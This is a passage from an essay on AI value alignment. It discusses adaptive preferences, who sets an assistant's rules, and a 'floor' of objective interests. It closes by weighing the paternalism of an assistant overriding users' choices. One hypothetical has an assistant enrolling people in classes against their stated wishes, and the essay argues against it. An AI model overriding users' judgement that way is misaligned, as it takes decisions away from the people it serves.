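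Some evidence suggests that a wider range of people would choose different rules. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States held discussions that produced different rules from developers'. Li supports involving such groups but warns that the results may depend on whether a community has the institutions to organise these discussions.

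Wider participation does not remove adaptation from the data. If developers pay the weaver to rate answers about careers, her ratings will reflect what she has learned to expect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that, when raters disagree sharply, developers might give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That could protect people who know an answer would hurt them, but it would also favour the banker, who objects to living on $40,000, over the cleaner, who doesn't. It would do little for Jayamma, who saw nothing wrong with how her employer treated her.

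### A floor, and the danger of going beyond it

Gabriel suggests that AI systems should not damage people's objective interests. People disagree about what makes a life go well, but most accept that health, nutrition, shelter, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth are part of it. An assistant could avoid damaging these interests without making anybody healthier or better educated against her will, and it could still tell the weaver about the evening classes.

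This floor works better for wants that have shrunk than for wants that have grown. It gives the assistant a reason to mention the classes even if nothing in the weaver's choices suggests that she would like them. It doesn't determine whether the householder should have three rooms or five, provided that she can keep up the repayments without harming her health or her family. It seems reasonable for an assistant to leave that decision to her.

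Some critics of idealisation would say the greater danger is a system that overrides its users' judgement about what is good for them. This paternalism objection is stronger for AI than for a single official, because one widely used assistant can make the same mistake with millions of people. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system trying to infer people's "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear that a single AI in charge of satisfying all humanity's preferences would in practice impose its creators' values.

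The Stanford slides would allow a system to override a preference that seriously harms others, was formed under poor conditions, or contributes to a collective-action problem, in which people's separate choices leave them all worse off. The system should always explain itself and allow appeals. Even so, these exceptions could apply widely. The weaver formed her preference under poor conditions, and everyone in Model 2 is in a collective-action problem.

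A system would also often be wrong about whose preferences had adapted. Suppose 1,000 people tell an assistant that they don't want any more education, but 100 of them would be glad of a class if they tried one. If the assistant correctly identifies 80 of those 100 but also picks out a fifth of the other 900, it will be wrong about 180 of the 260 people it picks. If it mentions a class to all 260, the 180 lose a few seconds reading a message they don't need. If it enrols them all, it overrides 180 people to help 80. It can mention the class once, explain why, and drop the subject if the person says no.
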